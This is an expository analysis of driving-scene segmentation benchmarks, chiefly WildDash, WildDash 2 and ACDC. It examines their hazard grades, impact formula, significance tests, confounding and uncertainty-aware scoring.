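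The benchmark scores 26 of the 80 classes. Nineteen come from Cityscapes, which makes it easy to evaluate existing networks. The additions include van, pickup, road markings and the car's own bonnet. The version for registered researchers leaves faces and number plates unaltered, because a network trained on blurred faces may learn to mistake any blurred patch for a face.

The share of frames with each hazard varies enormously:

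| Cluster | Low severity | High severity | Frames with high severity (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 34.0% | 41.0% | 2,063 |
| Hood | 16.3% | 18.9% | 951 |
| Coverage | 16.0% | 10.6% | 533 |
| Overexposure | 6.8% | 8.2% | 413 |
| Underexposure | 5.7% | 6.7% | 337 |
| Blur | 43.4% | 6.0% | 302 |
| Windscreen | 33.3% | 4.1% | 206 |
| Particles | 4.4% | 1.9% | 96 |
| Variations | 5.2% | 0.5% | 25 |
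| Distortion | 9.4% | 0.1% | 5 |

The last column is the percentage multiplied by 5,032. Only a quarter of the frames are free of occlusion, so in practice it describes ordinary traffic. The dataset has very few frames with severe particles, variations or distortion. If these are spread evenly between the public and hidden parts, the hidden benchmark has about 15 severe frames for particles, four for variations and perhaps one for distortion.

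Zendel and colleagues list these three gaps among the dataset's limitations. The public videos contained no strong examples of lens distortion. The first WildDash had filled this gap by artificially distorting a few images, but the team chose not to do so again because they wanted WildDash 2 to contain only real images. That is a reasonable choice, but it means the benchmark can hardly test the distortion cluster, even though lens distortion is among the easiest of the ten hazards to imitate by computer.

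### Sorting video with hazard classifiers

Finding these frames by eye took a lot of work, so Zendel and colleagues used the finished grades to train ten networks, one for each cluster, to predict "none", "low" or "high" for a frame. They trained the networks on 80% of the frames and tested them on the rest. Accuracy ranged from 53% for blur to 94% for variations, but these figures are misleading on their own. For variations, always answering "none" would also be right 94% of the time, because so few frames have any.

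A person searching for hazards needs to know how many frames the network flags and how many of those are useful. Both numbers can be calculated from the paper's tables of right and wrong answers, which cover 1,061 test frames. Here a frame counts as flagged if the network predicted "low" or "high".

| Cluster | Frames with the hazard | Frames flagged | Flagged frames that have the hazard | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "none" |
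|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 154 | 116 | 104 | 91.4% | 85.5% |
| Particles | 77 | 247 | 66 | 80.0% | 92.7% |
| Blur | 517 | 589 | 354 | 53.0% | 51.3% |
| Variations | 64 | 10 | 8 | 94.4% | 94.0% |

For overexposure, a person could look at 116 frames instead of 1,061 and still find two thirds of the cases. The particles network is less accurate than always answering "none", but quite useful for searching, because it finds 66 of the 77 relevant frames and leaves out more than three quarters of the material. The variations network misses almost all cases, including three of the four severe ones. Zendel and colleagues estimate that the networks for coverage, hood, occlusion, overexposure, windscreen and underexposure cut the work of finding interesting frames to about a tenth. They do not consider 5,000 frames enough to recognise hazards reliably in arbitrary driving footage.

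The poor result for blur may partly reflect inconsistent human grades. In 330 of the 1,061 frames, the network confused "low" with "none", a distinction on which people would probably disagree too. But the networks also used images reduced to 768 × 432 pixels, and slight blur disappears when an image shrinks, so the result doesn't show how consistent the human grades are.

Using such networks to collect the next dataset would carry its own risk, because they learned from frames that people had already recognised as hazardous and will mostly find similar ones. They would probably miss an unusual kind of glare that resembles nothing in WildDash 2, and the footage showing it would be discarded.

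### What an expert checklist can miss

The checklist has grown by 523 entries since 2015, to 1,470, according to Zendel (2023) in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*. Some of the new entries may be more specific versions of old ones, but the growth suggests that a year of systematic work by ten people had not found everything. Zendel does not claim completeness, and writes that test data can never fully match the open world in which computer vision systems operate.

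HAZOP also mostly examines one deviation at a time. Some entries involve several things at once, such as a lamp and its mirror image. But fog at night, seen through a dirty windscreen, combines three entries, and the method has no step for examining such combinations. The 947 entries form 447,931 possible pairs. WildDash covers some combinations by accident, because real images often contain more than one hazard, but nobody planned which ones.

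A more basic difficulty is that many entries define a hazard by comparison with what is "expected", such as more light or less contrast than expected. The experts set these expectations from their knowledge of cameras and streets, but what is unusual for a neural network depends on its training images. If all the buses in those images were yellow, the network may fail on a bus of another color that no expert would find remarkable. The list covers fog and glare well because they remove information from the image and make it harder for people to interpret too. The variations cluster is meant to cover unfamiliar objects in plain view, but the experts can only include what looks unusual to them.

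*UnrealStereo* (2016), which came from outside the group, presents a tool for generating stereo test data, inspired by the 2015 checklist. It criticises the original framework for needing "a lot of manual annotation" of the hazardous areas, which the tool outlines automatically. The tool's makers had an interest in making the manual approach look laborious, but the WildDash group's experience supports their criticism. In the 2015 trial, the experts marked only one example of each hazard per dataset because marking all of them would have taken too much work, and for WildDash the group graded whole images instead of outlining areas. Generating the images avoids this manual work, but hazards can still be missed, because a program can only outline those that somebody has thought to put in the scene.

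## What WildDash scores show and how far they can be trusted

In 2018, Zendel and colleagues tested three networks on the first version of WildDash. All three had the same dilated residual architecture and were trained from scratch with nearly the same settings, but on different images. The first used Cityscapes, the second a subset of Mapillary Vistas with a similar number of images, and the third all of Mapillary's public images. The table gives their mIoU in percent.

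| Training images | Cityscapes | Mapillary | WildDash, public validation set | WildDash, hidden test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 63.79 | 30.31 | 16.5 | 15.4 |
| Part of Mapillary | 44.81 | 50.24 | 29.3 | 27.4 |
| All public Mapillary images | 46.34 | 52.34 | 30.7 | 29.8 |

The network trained on Cityscapes scored 63.79 on the Cityscapes validation images, the highest score in the table. Those images come from only three sequences in Central European cities. On the WildDash test, the same network scored 15.4, the lowest in the table and little more than half the score of either Mapillary network.

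### Variety or quantity

Mapillary has more varied images than Cityscapes, but it also has about six times as many, so comparing only the first and third networks would not show whether variety or quantity made the difference. The second network, trained on a part of Mapillary with about as many images as Cityscapes, largely separates the two effects. Switching from Cityscapes to this part of Mapillary raised the WildDash test score by 12.0 points, and using all of Mapillary added another 2.4.

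The third network differed in one training setting, the schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes with each batch of images. Zendel and colleagues lowered the rate in steps, every 17 passes through the full Mapillary set instead of every 100 passes through the smaller sets. Both intervals come to roughly 300,000 images, so the schedules are comparable. But they report only one run for each training set, and a second run from another random start could easily differ by a point, so the 2.4-point difference is much less certain than the 12.0-point one.

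The Mapillary images' similarity to those in WildDash, as well as their variety, could explain why they helped. Both datasets consist of uploaded pictures from many countries and cameras, so a network trained on Mapillary has been trained on more images like those in the test. The other columns of the table fit this explanation. On Mapillary, the Cityscapes network scored 20 points less than the network trained on a similar number of Mapillary images. On Cityscapes, the Mapillary network scored 19 points less. If varied training images had prepared the Mapillary network for any kind of street, it should have lost clearly less on the unfamiliar dataset than the Cityscapes network did. It did lose somewhat less in relative terms, 30% against 40%.

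Zendel and colleagues may be right that the Cityscapes network cannot cope with visual hazards, but the low WildDash score in the table is weak evidence for their conclusion. The network's score fell from 63.79 on Cityscapes to 30.31 on Mapillary, where most images show clear weather and daylight. That is more than two thirds of the drop from Cityscapes to WildDash. Scores on different datasets are not strictly comparable, but unfamiliar countries, cameras and street layouts probably explain a good part of the loss. Measuring the effect of the hazards requires comparing images within WildDash.

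### The impact formula

For each hazard, WildDash computes one score for the images graded "none", one for "low" and one for "high", and then combines them into a single number, the impact. On its website, WildDash defines it as

$$\text{impact} = \frac{\min(s_{\text{low}},\, s_{\text{high}})}{\max(s_{\text{none}},\, s_{\text{low}})} - 1$$

where $s$ is the network's score on each group. An impact of −10% stands for a loss of one tenth. In the 2018 paper the impact has the opposite sign, so the same loss appears as 0.10.

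The formula uses the "low" group twice because it contains borderline cases, such as a light smear on the windscreen, which may or may not affect a network. It takes the worse of the "low" and "high" scores as the score with the hazard, and the better of the "none" and "low" scores as the score without it.

The formula in the 2018 paper contains a mistake. Zendel and colleagues printed it as

$$1 - \frac{\min(s_{\text{low}},\, s_{\text{none}})}{\max(s_{\text{low}},\, s_{\text{high}})}$$

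with "none" and "high" in each other's places. For overexposure, the network trained on all of Mapillary scored 32.2 on images graded "none", 23.5 on "low" and 17.0 on "high". The printed formula gives 1 − 23.5 / 23.5 = 0, as if glare did no harm at all. With the two terms swapped back, the result is 1 − 17.0 / 32.2 = 0.47, which is the value in the paper's own table. The other nine values also match the corrected formula, apart from rounding, so the mistake affects only the printed equation.

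The main text of the paper breaks down the scores by hazard for this one network:

| Hazard | None | Low | High | Change from "none" to "high" | Published impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | −47% | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | −34% | 0.34 |
| Hood | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | −32% | 0.32 |
| Coverage | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | −8% | 0.17 |
| Distortion | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | −15% | 0.15 |
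| Windscreen | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | −13% | 0.12 |
| Variations | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | −4% | 0.09 |
| Blur | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | +6% | 0.08 |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | +15% | 0.05 |
| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | −3% | 0.03 |

For the first three hazards, the score falls substantially with each grade of severity, but with blur the network did best on the heavily blurred images, scoring 32.8 against 31.0 on the sharp ones. The published impact of blur is still a loss of 8%, because the calculation leaves out the good score on "high" and compares "low" with "none" (1 − 28.6 / 31.0). Zendel and colleagues list blur among the hazards with a high impact, which contradicts their table.

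Occlusion also seems to help, with scores rising by 15%. For this hazard, the benchmark scores only people and vehicles, and leaves out the class that covers the largest area because that is normally the object in front. Images without occlusion often show a nearly empty road where the few vehicles are small and far away. This could explain the low score of 26.4 for "none", though the paper doesn't examine it.

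The simple comparison gives a loss of 8% for coverage, but the formula gives 17% because images with slightly covered roads happened to score best and became its baseline.

### Why the formula never shows a benefit

The website adds that WildDash sets positive impacts to zero. This rule is never needed. The smaller of $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ can't be greater than $s_{\text{low}}$, and the larger of $s_{\text{none}}$ and $s_{\text{low}}$ can't be less than $s_{\text{low}}$, so

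$$\min(s_{\text{low}},\, s_{\text{high}}) \;\le\; s_{\text{low}} \;\le\; \max(s_{\text{none}},\, s_{\text{low}})$$

The fraction is therefore at most 1, and the impact at most zero. The impact is zero only if the score does not fall from "none" to "low" or from "low" to "high". Otherwise, the formula gives a loss.

This would matter little if the group scores were exact, but each is an average over a limited number of images. Suppose a hazard has no effect on a network that averages 30 points. If scores on single images have a standard deviation of 10 points and each group has 25 images, each group score has a standard error of 2 points. Chance alone then decides the order of the three scores. Only one of the six possible orders gives an impact of zero, so five out of six harmless hazards will appear harmful.

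The expected value of the larger of two such scores is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.56, standard errors above the true average, and the smaller is expected to be equally far below it. The expected gap between numerator and denominator is therefore 1.13 standard errors, or 2.3 points in the example, so the harmless hazard gets an average impact of about −7%. A plain comparison of "high" with "none" would also vary by chance, but would be too high about as often as too low.

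The first WildDash test set has 141 ordinary images, divided among three severity grades, so the groups of severe images were often small. Published impacts of 0.03 to 0.09, such as those for particles, occlusion, blur and variations, are about what one would expect if the hazards had no effect. These hazards may still be harmful, since a real effect can go undetected in ten or twenty images. The 2018 paper concludes that each hazard strongly influences the output of the three networks, a much stronger claim than these numbers support.

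The bias disappears when a hazard greatly reduces performance. The three scores for overexposure are so far apart that small errors would not change which groups the formula picks, so the 0.47 has ordinary uncertainty but is not inflated by this bias.

The impact is also a ratio, which can mislead anyone who uses it to compare networks. A network that scores 32 without glare and 17 with severe glare has an impact of −47%. A better one that scores 40 and 20 has an impact of −50%, although it does better on both kinds of image. A useless network that scores 5 on everything has an impact of zero. The impact shows which hazards lower a particular network's score the most, relative to its own best performance, but choosing between networks requires the scores themselves.

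### Significance tests in WildDash 2

For the second edition, Zendel and colleagues added a test of whether each difference in scores could be due to chance. The benchmark scores each frame and then averages the scores, according to the WildDash FAQ. Each group of frames therefore has a list of scores, and two such lists can be compared with a *Mann–Whitney U test*.

The test compares each frame that has the hazard with each frame that doesn't, and counts how often the frame without it scores higher. Suppose the scores are 20, 25 and 40 for three frames with glare, and 30, 35 and 45 for three without. The frame without glare scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs. Six scores can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and 8 of those splits are at least this lopsided in one direction or the other. The *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the hazard made no difference,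 is therefore 8 / 20, or 0.40. With so few frames, 7 out of 9 isn't enough to rule out chance.

Zendel and colleagues chose this test because it doesn't assume that scores follow a particular distribution, doesn't need matched pairs of frames, and works with groups of different sizes. They treat a result as significant if p is below 0.05. The WildDash 2 paper describes the p-value as the probability that both samples come from the same distribution, a common misreading. Zendel gives the correct definition in his 2023 thesis.

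The impacts below were measured in PQ on the hidden benchmark for two versions of a panoptic network called Seamless Scene Segmentation. The first trained only on Mapillary for 100 passes through the data, after which its PQ on the validation images stopped improving. The second continued from there for another 50 passes on 3,618 public WildDash 2 frames mixed with 3,618 Mapillary images.

| Hazard | Impact, Mapillary only | p | Impact, with WildDash 2 | p |
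|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | −46.6% | 0.0002 | −21.0% | 0.0008 |
| Particles | −30.0% | 0.0007 | −14.8% | 0.0595 |
| Windscreen | −28.7% | 0.0015 | −26.3% | 0.0028 |
| Underexposure | −28.4% | 0.0003 | −11.0% | 0.0057 |
| Blur | −22.6% | 0.0028 | −15.5% | 0.0588 |
| Overexposure | −15.7% | 0.0060 | −6.7% | 0.0595 |
| Variations | −12.3% | 0.1502 | −6.1% | 0.1115 |
| Hood | −8.8% | 0.0694 | −6.3% | 0.0191 |
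| Occlusion | −3.3% | 0.0202 | −2.6% | 0.1165 |
| Distortion | 0.0% | 0.0967 | 0.0% | 0.0914 |

For the network trained only on Mapillary, seven of the ten hazards have p-values below 0.05. Zendel and colleagues describe the impacts of eight as clearly significant, all except distortion and variations. The additional one is hood, with p = 0.069, though they note that it has a significant effect on one class, the car's own bonnet.

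A limit of 0.05 is meant for a single test. If none of the ten hazards had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one p-value below the limit. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.005. Coverage, underexposure, particles, windscreen and blur remain significant at that limit. Holm's method, which protects against false alarms equally well but relaxes the limit step by step as hazards pass, adds overexposure to this list. Occlusion is no longer significant after either correction.

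The same corrections leave much less for the second network. Coverage and windscreen pass the Bonferroni limit, and Holm's method adds underexposure.

This is much better evidence than the first edition could offer. Six hazards are associated with lower scores for a network trained on Mapillary, and chance is a poor explanation. However, the p-values are weak evidence of how large the loss is. Occlusion has p = 0.02 but an impact of only 3%, while variations has an impact four times as large but p = 0.15, probably because the hidden benchmark contains only about four severe examples. The test also compares ranked frames from two groups, whereas the impact is a ratio of averages from three, so a low p-value doesn't confirm the percentage beside it.

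The paper gives no error margins for the impacts, and some must be wide. The benchmark has perhaps 15 frames with severe fog, rain or snow in the air. To use invented figures, if PQ on single frames had a standard deviation of 10 points and clear frames averaged 40, an impact of −30% would have a margin of about 13 percentage points either way. With a margin that wide, particles, windscreen and underexposure, whose impacts are all between −28% and −30%, could rank in any order.

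### Training on WildDash 2

Zendel and colleagues used the same two networks to see whether hazard images are useful for training as well as testing. Training on the mixture raised PQ on the WildDash 2 benchmark from 37.6% to 42.2%. On Mapillary's validation images, PQ fell only slightly, from 35.1% to 34.1%.

The network trained only on Mapillary scored higher on WildDash 2 (37.6%) than on Mapillary itself (35.1%). Zendel and colleagues nevertheless say that reduced performance on WildDash 2 demonstrates the dataset's greater difficulty. According to the supplement reprinted in Zendel's thesis, the network had to distinguish 66 classes on Mapillary, including small items such as fire hydrants and surveillance cameras. On WildDash 2, the benchmark merges its output into 26 classes, many of them large or common. An easier class list can easily raise a score more than harder images lower it,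 so comparing these two scores doesn't show which dataset is more difficult. Comparing the two networks on one dataset is sound, because both are then scored on the same classes.

The supplement also reports the experiment for other starting datasets. Each of these has its own list of classes, so only the WildDash 2 columns allow a comparison between rows:

| First trained on | PQ on that dataset | PQ on WildDash 2 | PQ on that dataset, after training on the mixture | PQ on WildDash 2, after training on the mixture |
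|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 55.7% | 10.7% | 56.1% | 32.2% |
| Indian Driving Dataset | 47.7% | 15.3% | 46.4% | 29.4% |
| Mapillary | 35.1% | 37.6% | 34.1% | 42.2% |
| WildDash 2 only | 38.0% | 37.0% | – | – |

The networks that started on Cityscapes or the Indian dataset gained far more than the one that started on Mapillary. Unfamiliar classes explain only a little of this. Cityscapes contains just 12 pickups, and the network trained on it scored zero for pickups on WildDash 2 before the extra training and 41.1% after it. If all 26 classes count equally, that improvement accounts for about 1.6 of the 21.5 points the network gained.

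A network trained only on 3,618 frames from WildDash 2 also did almost as well on the benchmark as one trained on all 18,000 of Mapillary's training images (37.0% against 37.6%). This agrees with the 2018 result that the kind of image matters more than the number of images.

The impacts became smaller for every hazard except distortion, where they were already zero. The coverage impact fell by more than half, from −46.6% to −21.0%. A network that scored 40 on clear roads in both cases would improve from about 21 to 32 points on the worst-affected group for coverage, but only from 28.5 to 29.5 for windscreen. A shortage of training examples can't explain the small windscreen gain, since WildDash 2 has about twice as many frames with severe windscreen problems as with severe particles, and the particles impact halved. Perhaps the network can learn what a snow-covered road looks like, whereas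 drops and reflections differ from car to car and sometimes hide the road completely.

Other results fit the large gain for coverage. The supplement groups the classes into broad categories and scores each as a whole. PQ for flat surfaces such as roads and pavements rose from 71.6% to 86.2%, the largest gain of any category. For people it rose from 46.0% to 49.7%. The extra training helped much more with finding the road than with finding pedestrians, which the average of 42.2% doesn't show.

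The higher p-values after training don't show that the network generalises better, although Zendel and colleagues interpret them as a sign that it does. A p-value above 0.05 means that the data can't rule out chance, and an impact of −14.8% with p = 0.0595 may well be real. For hood, distortion and variations, the p-values fell. A direct test would compare the two networks frame by frame on images with severe hazards, and it would be sensitive because both networks processed the same frames.

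The experiment also lacks a control group. The extra training frames contained hazards, but they also came from dashcams, followed WildDash's labelling rules and came from the same search as the test frames. Training a third network with 3,618 ordinary dashcam frames instead, taken in good weather and labelled by the same rules, would show how much the hazards contributed. Since the impacts shrank, scores must have risen more, in relative terms, on frames with hazards than on frames without, so familiarity with dashcams is probably not the whole explanation. But it is unclear whether the network would do better on images of fog or snow from another source.

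Some caution is also warranted because the benchmark's makers ran these trials themselves and had access to the hidden labels. According to WildDash, other teams can submit only three times, to stop them from tuning their networks to the test. Nothing suggests that Zendel and colleagues did this, and their main result compares two of their own networks.

### Differences between images with and without a hazard

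Hazards rank very differently by impact in the two editions of WildDash, which suggests that an impact does not measure the harm a hazard does to Mapillary-trained networks in general. Particles had the smallest impact in 2018 and the second largest in 2022. Overexposure went from first place to sixth, and hood from third to eighth. The rank correlation between the two lists of ten is −0.03, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

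There are several ordinary explanations. The second edition used a different network, measured PQ instead of mIoU, and had more classes. In 2018 the groups were small, and the lens distortion was partly artificial. Even so, it would be a mistake to quote an impact as a fixed property of glare or fog, because it depends on the network, the metric and the set of images.

The choice of images also causes a more general problem, which statisticians call *confounding*. According to WildDash, an impact of −10% for blur means that the network will do 10% worse on an image with considerable blur than on a *similar* image without it. But the team sorted existing photographs into groups instead of photographing the same scenes with and without each hazard, so the groups differ in many other ways. Snow-covered roads are in cold countries and often outside cities, and there are fewer pedestrians at night.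 Any of these differences can change the score, and the formula counts all of their effects as the hazard's.

Zendel and colleagues also grouped their 2018 results by type of road. The network scored 19.6 in tunnels, 24.5 on highways, 31.3 in cities and 36.6 at roundabouts. This 17-point range is wider than the 15.2-point difference between images with no overexposure and those with severe overexposure.

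Consider a hazard that does no harm at all but is more common on highways. Suppose 60% of the images with the hazard show a highway and the rest a city, while only 10% of the images without it show a highway. Using the scores above, the averages are

$$\text{with the hazard: } 0.6 \times 24.5 + 0.4 \times 31.3 = 27.2$$

$$\text{without it: } 0.1 \times 24.5 + 0.9 \times 31.3 = 30.6$$

The harmless hazard appears to lower the network's score by 11%. More images would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the wrong difference more precise. With enough images, a Mann–Whitney test would show a significant difference, and that result would be correct, since the groups do differ.

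Zendel and colleagues attribute the low score for tunnels to poor light, large surfaces without texture and the rarity of tunnels in the training images. Poor light is a visual hazard, but the other two reasons are unrelated to it. If many of the severely underexposed images show tunnels, the measured impact of underexposure will also include the effect of bare concrete walls.

Confounding can also hide harm. The network may have scored best on the heavily blurred images of 2018 because they happened to show simple scenes. Zendel and colleagues suggest that it did well on roundabouts because these scenes resemble one another and cars drive slowly there, which reduces motion blur. Since a score can reflect several causes at once, the good result on blurred images doesn't show that blur is harmless.

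Hazards also occur together, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. Rain often brings drops on the windscreen, a dark sky and a wet road that reflects headlights, so one photograph can count as severe for windscreen, underexposure and coverage at once. Even if only the drops cause errors, all three hazards will appear harmful. And because the WildDash team picked images that had something wrong with them, an image graded "none" for glare may well show fog. That lowers the baseline score and makes glare look less harmful than it would in a comparison with clear images.

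Some of this can be corrected with WildDash's existing labels. The first edition records seven kinds of surroundings and five kinds of road layout, so one could compare images of straight highways with and without glare. But combining these categories with three grades of severity makes 105 groups for 141 images. WildDash 2 has enough images for a rougher analysis, such as a regression that estimates the effects of all ten hazards and the type of road together. No such analysis accounts for unrecorded differences, such as camera quality. Photographing the same place with and without the hazard would be more reliable.

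### Images on which networks disagree

WildDash images can also be used to compare networks without hazard grades or labels, as Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2021) did in *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*. They reasoned that if two networks label the same image very differently, at least one of them must be wrong. A program can search any number of unlabelled images for such disagreements, and people then need to judge only the few it finds.

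For each pair of networks, the program measures how well their two outputs agree, using mIoU with one output in place of the ground truth, and picks the image with the lowest agreement. Without restrictions, this search keeps returning the same kind of error on very large objects, so Yan and colleagues search separately for each class. The output of one network, the "defender", determines which images count as containing, say, a bus. An image qualifies only if the bus covers a typical share of the picture, between the first and third quartiles in the training data. The networks then swap roles.

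Network A's *aggressiveness* against network B is A's average score divided by B's on the images selected with B as the defender. If A averages 45 points and B averages 30, the ratio is 1.5. A's *resistance* is the same ratio on the images selected with A as the defender. A statistical model turns the ratios for all pairs into two rankings.

In their main experiment, Yan and colleagues compared ten networks trained on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, using 833 images selected from more than 100,000 on the web. All ten networks had scored above 60% on PASCAL VOC, but about 85% of their scores on individual selected images were below 60%. BlitzNet, a fast network, ranked seventh on PASCAL VOC but third for aggressiveness and second for resistance.

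They then repeated the search on the 4,256 public WildDash 2 images with four networks from 2019 and 2020, all trained mainly on Cityscapes. To save work, they replaced the pixel labels with a simpler judgement, in which two postgraduate students looked at pairs of outputs and chose the better one. The rankings for aggressiveness and resistance were identical:

| Network | mIoU on Cityscapes | Rank on Cityscapes | Rank on WildDash 2 |
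|---|---|---|---|
| HANet | 83.2% | 1 | 1 |
| DGCNet | 82.0% | 2 | 4 |
| DANet | 81.5% | 3 | 2 |
| Panoptic-DeepLab | 80.9% | 4 | 3 |

Yan and colleagues attribute HANet's first place to its extra training data, the coarsely labelled Cityscapes images and Mapillary. They suggest that DGCNet dropped to last place because its elaborate design, which links distant parts of an image, fitted Cityscapes too closely.

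The first explanation agrees with the WildDash group's own training experiments, but HANet also has a different architecture, and nobody tested it without the extra data. The second is little more than a guess. The other three networks trained on the same images, and their Cityscapes scores are within 1.1 points of one another. If the rankings on Cityscapes and WildDash 2 were unrelated, the best of the three on Cityscapes would still come last on WildDash 2 one time in three. It is safer to conclude that a half-point lead on Cityscapes is no reason to expect a better result on difficult roads.

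The method avoids several weaknesses of the impact formula. Both networks in a pair label the same images, so differences in place, road or traffic can't favour one of them, though such differences can distort a comparison between foggy and clear images. The method also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as severe glare. But the selected images are the ones in the collection on which the networks disagree most, so the results can't show how often a network fails in ordinary use. Yan and colleagues did not break down their WildDash results by hazard, so an engineer can't tell from the rankings whether DGCNet had trouble with snow, darkness or unfamiliar vehicles.

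A search for disagreement also misses errors that all the networks share. If fog hides a cyclist and four networks all label the spot as road, the program skips the image because their outputs agree. Networks trained on the same Cityscapes images are especially likely to make the same mistakes. To find those errors, someone still has to choose the image because it is foggy and label the cyclist by hand.

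## Experiments that change the conditions and keep the scene

WildDash compares foggy images with clear images of other streets, so its score for fog also depends on how those streets differ. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the street the same and changing the conditions. Some drive the same route again in worse weather, and others digitally add fog, darkness or blur to clear images.

Sakaridis and colleagues recorded ACDC over several days in Switzerland, mainly in towns but also on highways and country roads. They drove each route in fog, at night, in rain or in snow, and again in clear daylight. They picked 4,006 images from the adverse drives, about 1,000 for each condition, and paired each one with an image of the same place in clear weather.

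Each drive in ACDC has only one adverse condition. The foggy images, for instance, come from daytime drives without rain or snow. This keeps the four conditions separate, but the dataset can't be used to study the effect of rain at night.

### Pairing images by GPS

The camera stored its GPS position as it recorded. Sakaridis and colleagues use these positions to match the foggy and clear drives as whole sequences. They choose the pairing with the smallest total distance between partners that keeps both drives in order, so if one foggy image comes later than another, its clear partner can't come earlier than the other's. Simply pairing each foggy image with the nearest clear one would fail when a route passes the same junction twice, because the nearest clear image may face the other way.

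Images chosen from the same drive are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, so few are near-copies. The training, validation and test sets are split by location, regardless of weather, so a network can't be trained on a snowy picture of a street and then tested on the same street in fog. Each condition has 500 test images.

### Labelling what nobody can see

Images taken in adverse conditions often contain *invalid regions*, parts whose content even a person can't make out from that image alone. Sakaridis and colleagues wanted to score these regions instead of leaving them void, so they split the labelling into two stages.

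In stage 1, an annotator works only from the adverse image and leaves every unclear pixel blank. In stage 2, the annotator also uses the clear partner image and the video around the adverse image to fill in blanks and correct mistakes. In one snowy image, nobody could identify a patch in the lower right corner in stage 1, but the clear image showed that it was road.

A mask accompanies the finished labels and marks each pixel as invalid if its label changed between the stages, and valid otherwise. About 85% of all pixels are labelled and valid. Stage 2 supplied labels for half of the remaining 15%. The other half stayed void, so the least recognisable 7.5% of pixels still don't count towards any score.

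In stage 2, annotators had up to 20 minutes per image, not counting quality control, and worked first on road users and on distant or unclear objects.

The clear image helps annotators label roads more than road users, because it comes from a different drive. It shows where the pavement runs under the snow, but not whether somebody was standing on it. To identify people, the annotator depends on the video, where a cyclist hidden in the dark may become visible a second later. The labels in invalid regions are therefore probably more complete for roads and buildings than for people.

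### Scoring a network's doubts

The masks make it possible to test whether a network is unsure where people are unsure. For this task, the network has to give each pixel a confidence between 0 and 1 as well as a class. The evaluation then picks a threshold and treats every pixel with a lower confidence as one that the network has declared invalid. For each class, the *uncertainty-aware IoU* is

$$UIoU = \frac{TP + TI}{TP + TI + FP + FN + FI}$$

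TI (true invalid) is the number of pixels of that class that are invalid in the mask and declared invalid by the network. FI (false invalid) is the number of pixels of that class that the network declared invalid although people could recognise them. The other terms have their usual meaning and count only pixels at or above the threshold. The final score, AUIoU, is the average over many thresholds between 0 and 1.

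Suppose 100 pixels show a person, 80 of them clearly and 20 in deep shadow. A network labels 70 of the clear pixels and 5 of the dark ones as person, and the other 25 as road. It also labels 5 clear road pixels as person. Its ordinary IoU is 75 / 105, or 71.4%. Now suppose its confidence is 0.3 on the dark pixels and 0.9 everywhere else.

| Threshold | TP | TI | FP | FN | FI | UIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
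| Up to 0.3 | 75 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 71.4% |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 70 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 85.7% |
| Above 0.9 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20.0% |

With evenly spread thresholds, the AUIoU is 0.3 × 71.4 + 0.6 × 85.7 + 0.1 × 20.0 = 74.9%. The network's low confidence in its labels in the shadow raises the score by 3.5 points. If its confidence on the clear pixels were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the AUIoU would be 55.1% with the same labels.

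This sensitivity may explain why DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network, had a lower AUIoU with its own confidence values (67.8%) than with complete confidence everywhere (70.0%). Sakaridis and colleagues used the probability that segmentation networks already assign to the winning class as the measure of confidence, and they conclude that it is a poor one. But the score also penalises any confidence below 1 on a clear pixel, even when that confidence is appropriate. A network that is right on 80% of a group of clear pixels and states a confidence of 0.8 for them is perfectly calibrated but still loses points.

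A further test measured how much a network could gain by using the true masks as the confidence, with 0 on invalid pixels and 1 on the rest. For DeepLabv3+ networks trained on one condition each, this raised the score by 7.9 points at night and 4.4 in fog, but only 1.5 each in rain and snow.

AUIoU measures how well a network's uncertainty agrees with human uncertainty, while calibration concerns how well it agrees with the network's own errors. *Semantic Prism* (2026) describes a network trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC's 406 validation images. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of pixels classified correctly, was 8.5%, compared with 10.6% for SegFormer-B0, a small network of an older design. When a wrongly classified pixel was paired with a correct one, a separate risk estimate gave the wrong pixel the higher risk in 91% of pairs, compared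 with 89% using the network's ordinary confidence. Some confident errors still received a low risk. The network also made many errors overall, with an mIoU of only 46.9%.

### How Cityscapes networks do on ACDC

ACDC uses the 19 Cityscapes classes, so researchers can test a Cityscapes network on it without retraining. For their study of adaptation methods, Sakaridis and colleagues started from a DeepLabv2 network that scores 65.1% mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images. On ACDC's test images it scored 38.0%. They also tested four other networks trained on Cityscapes:

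| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 38.0 |
| HRNet | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| DANet | 34.7 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 33.3 | 33.1 |

All five models did worst at night and best in rain, but some of the errors at night matter little for driving. RefineNet's IoU for sky was 96.6% in rain and 0.1% at night, presumably because every sky in its training images was bright. Since the overall score is an average over 19 classes, sky accounts for 5.1 of the 23.6 points between RefineNet's rain and night scores.

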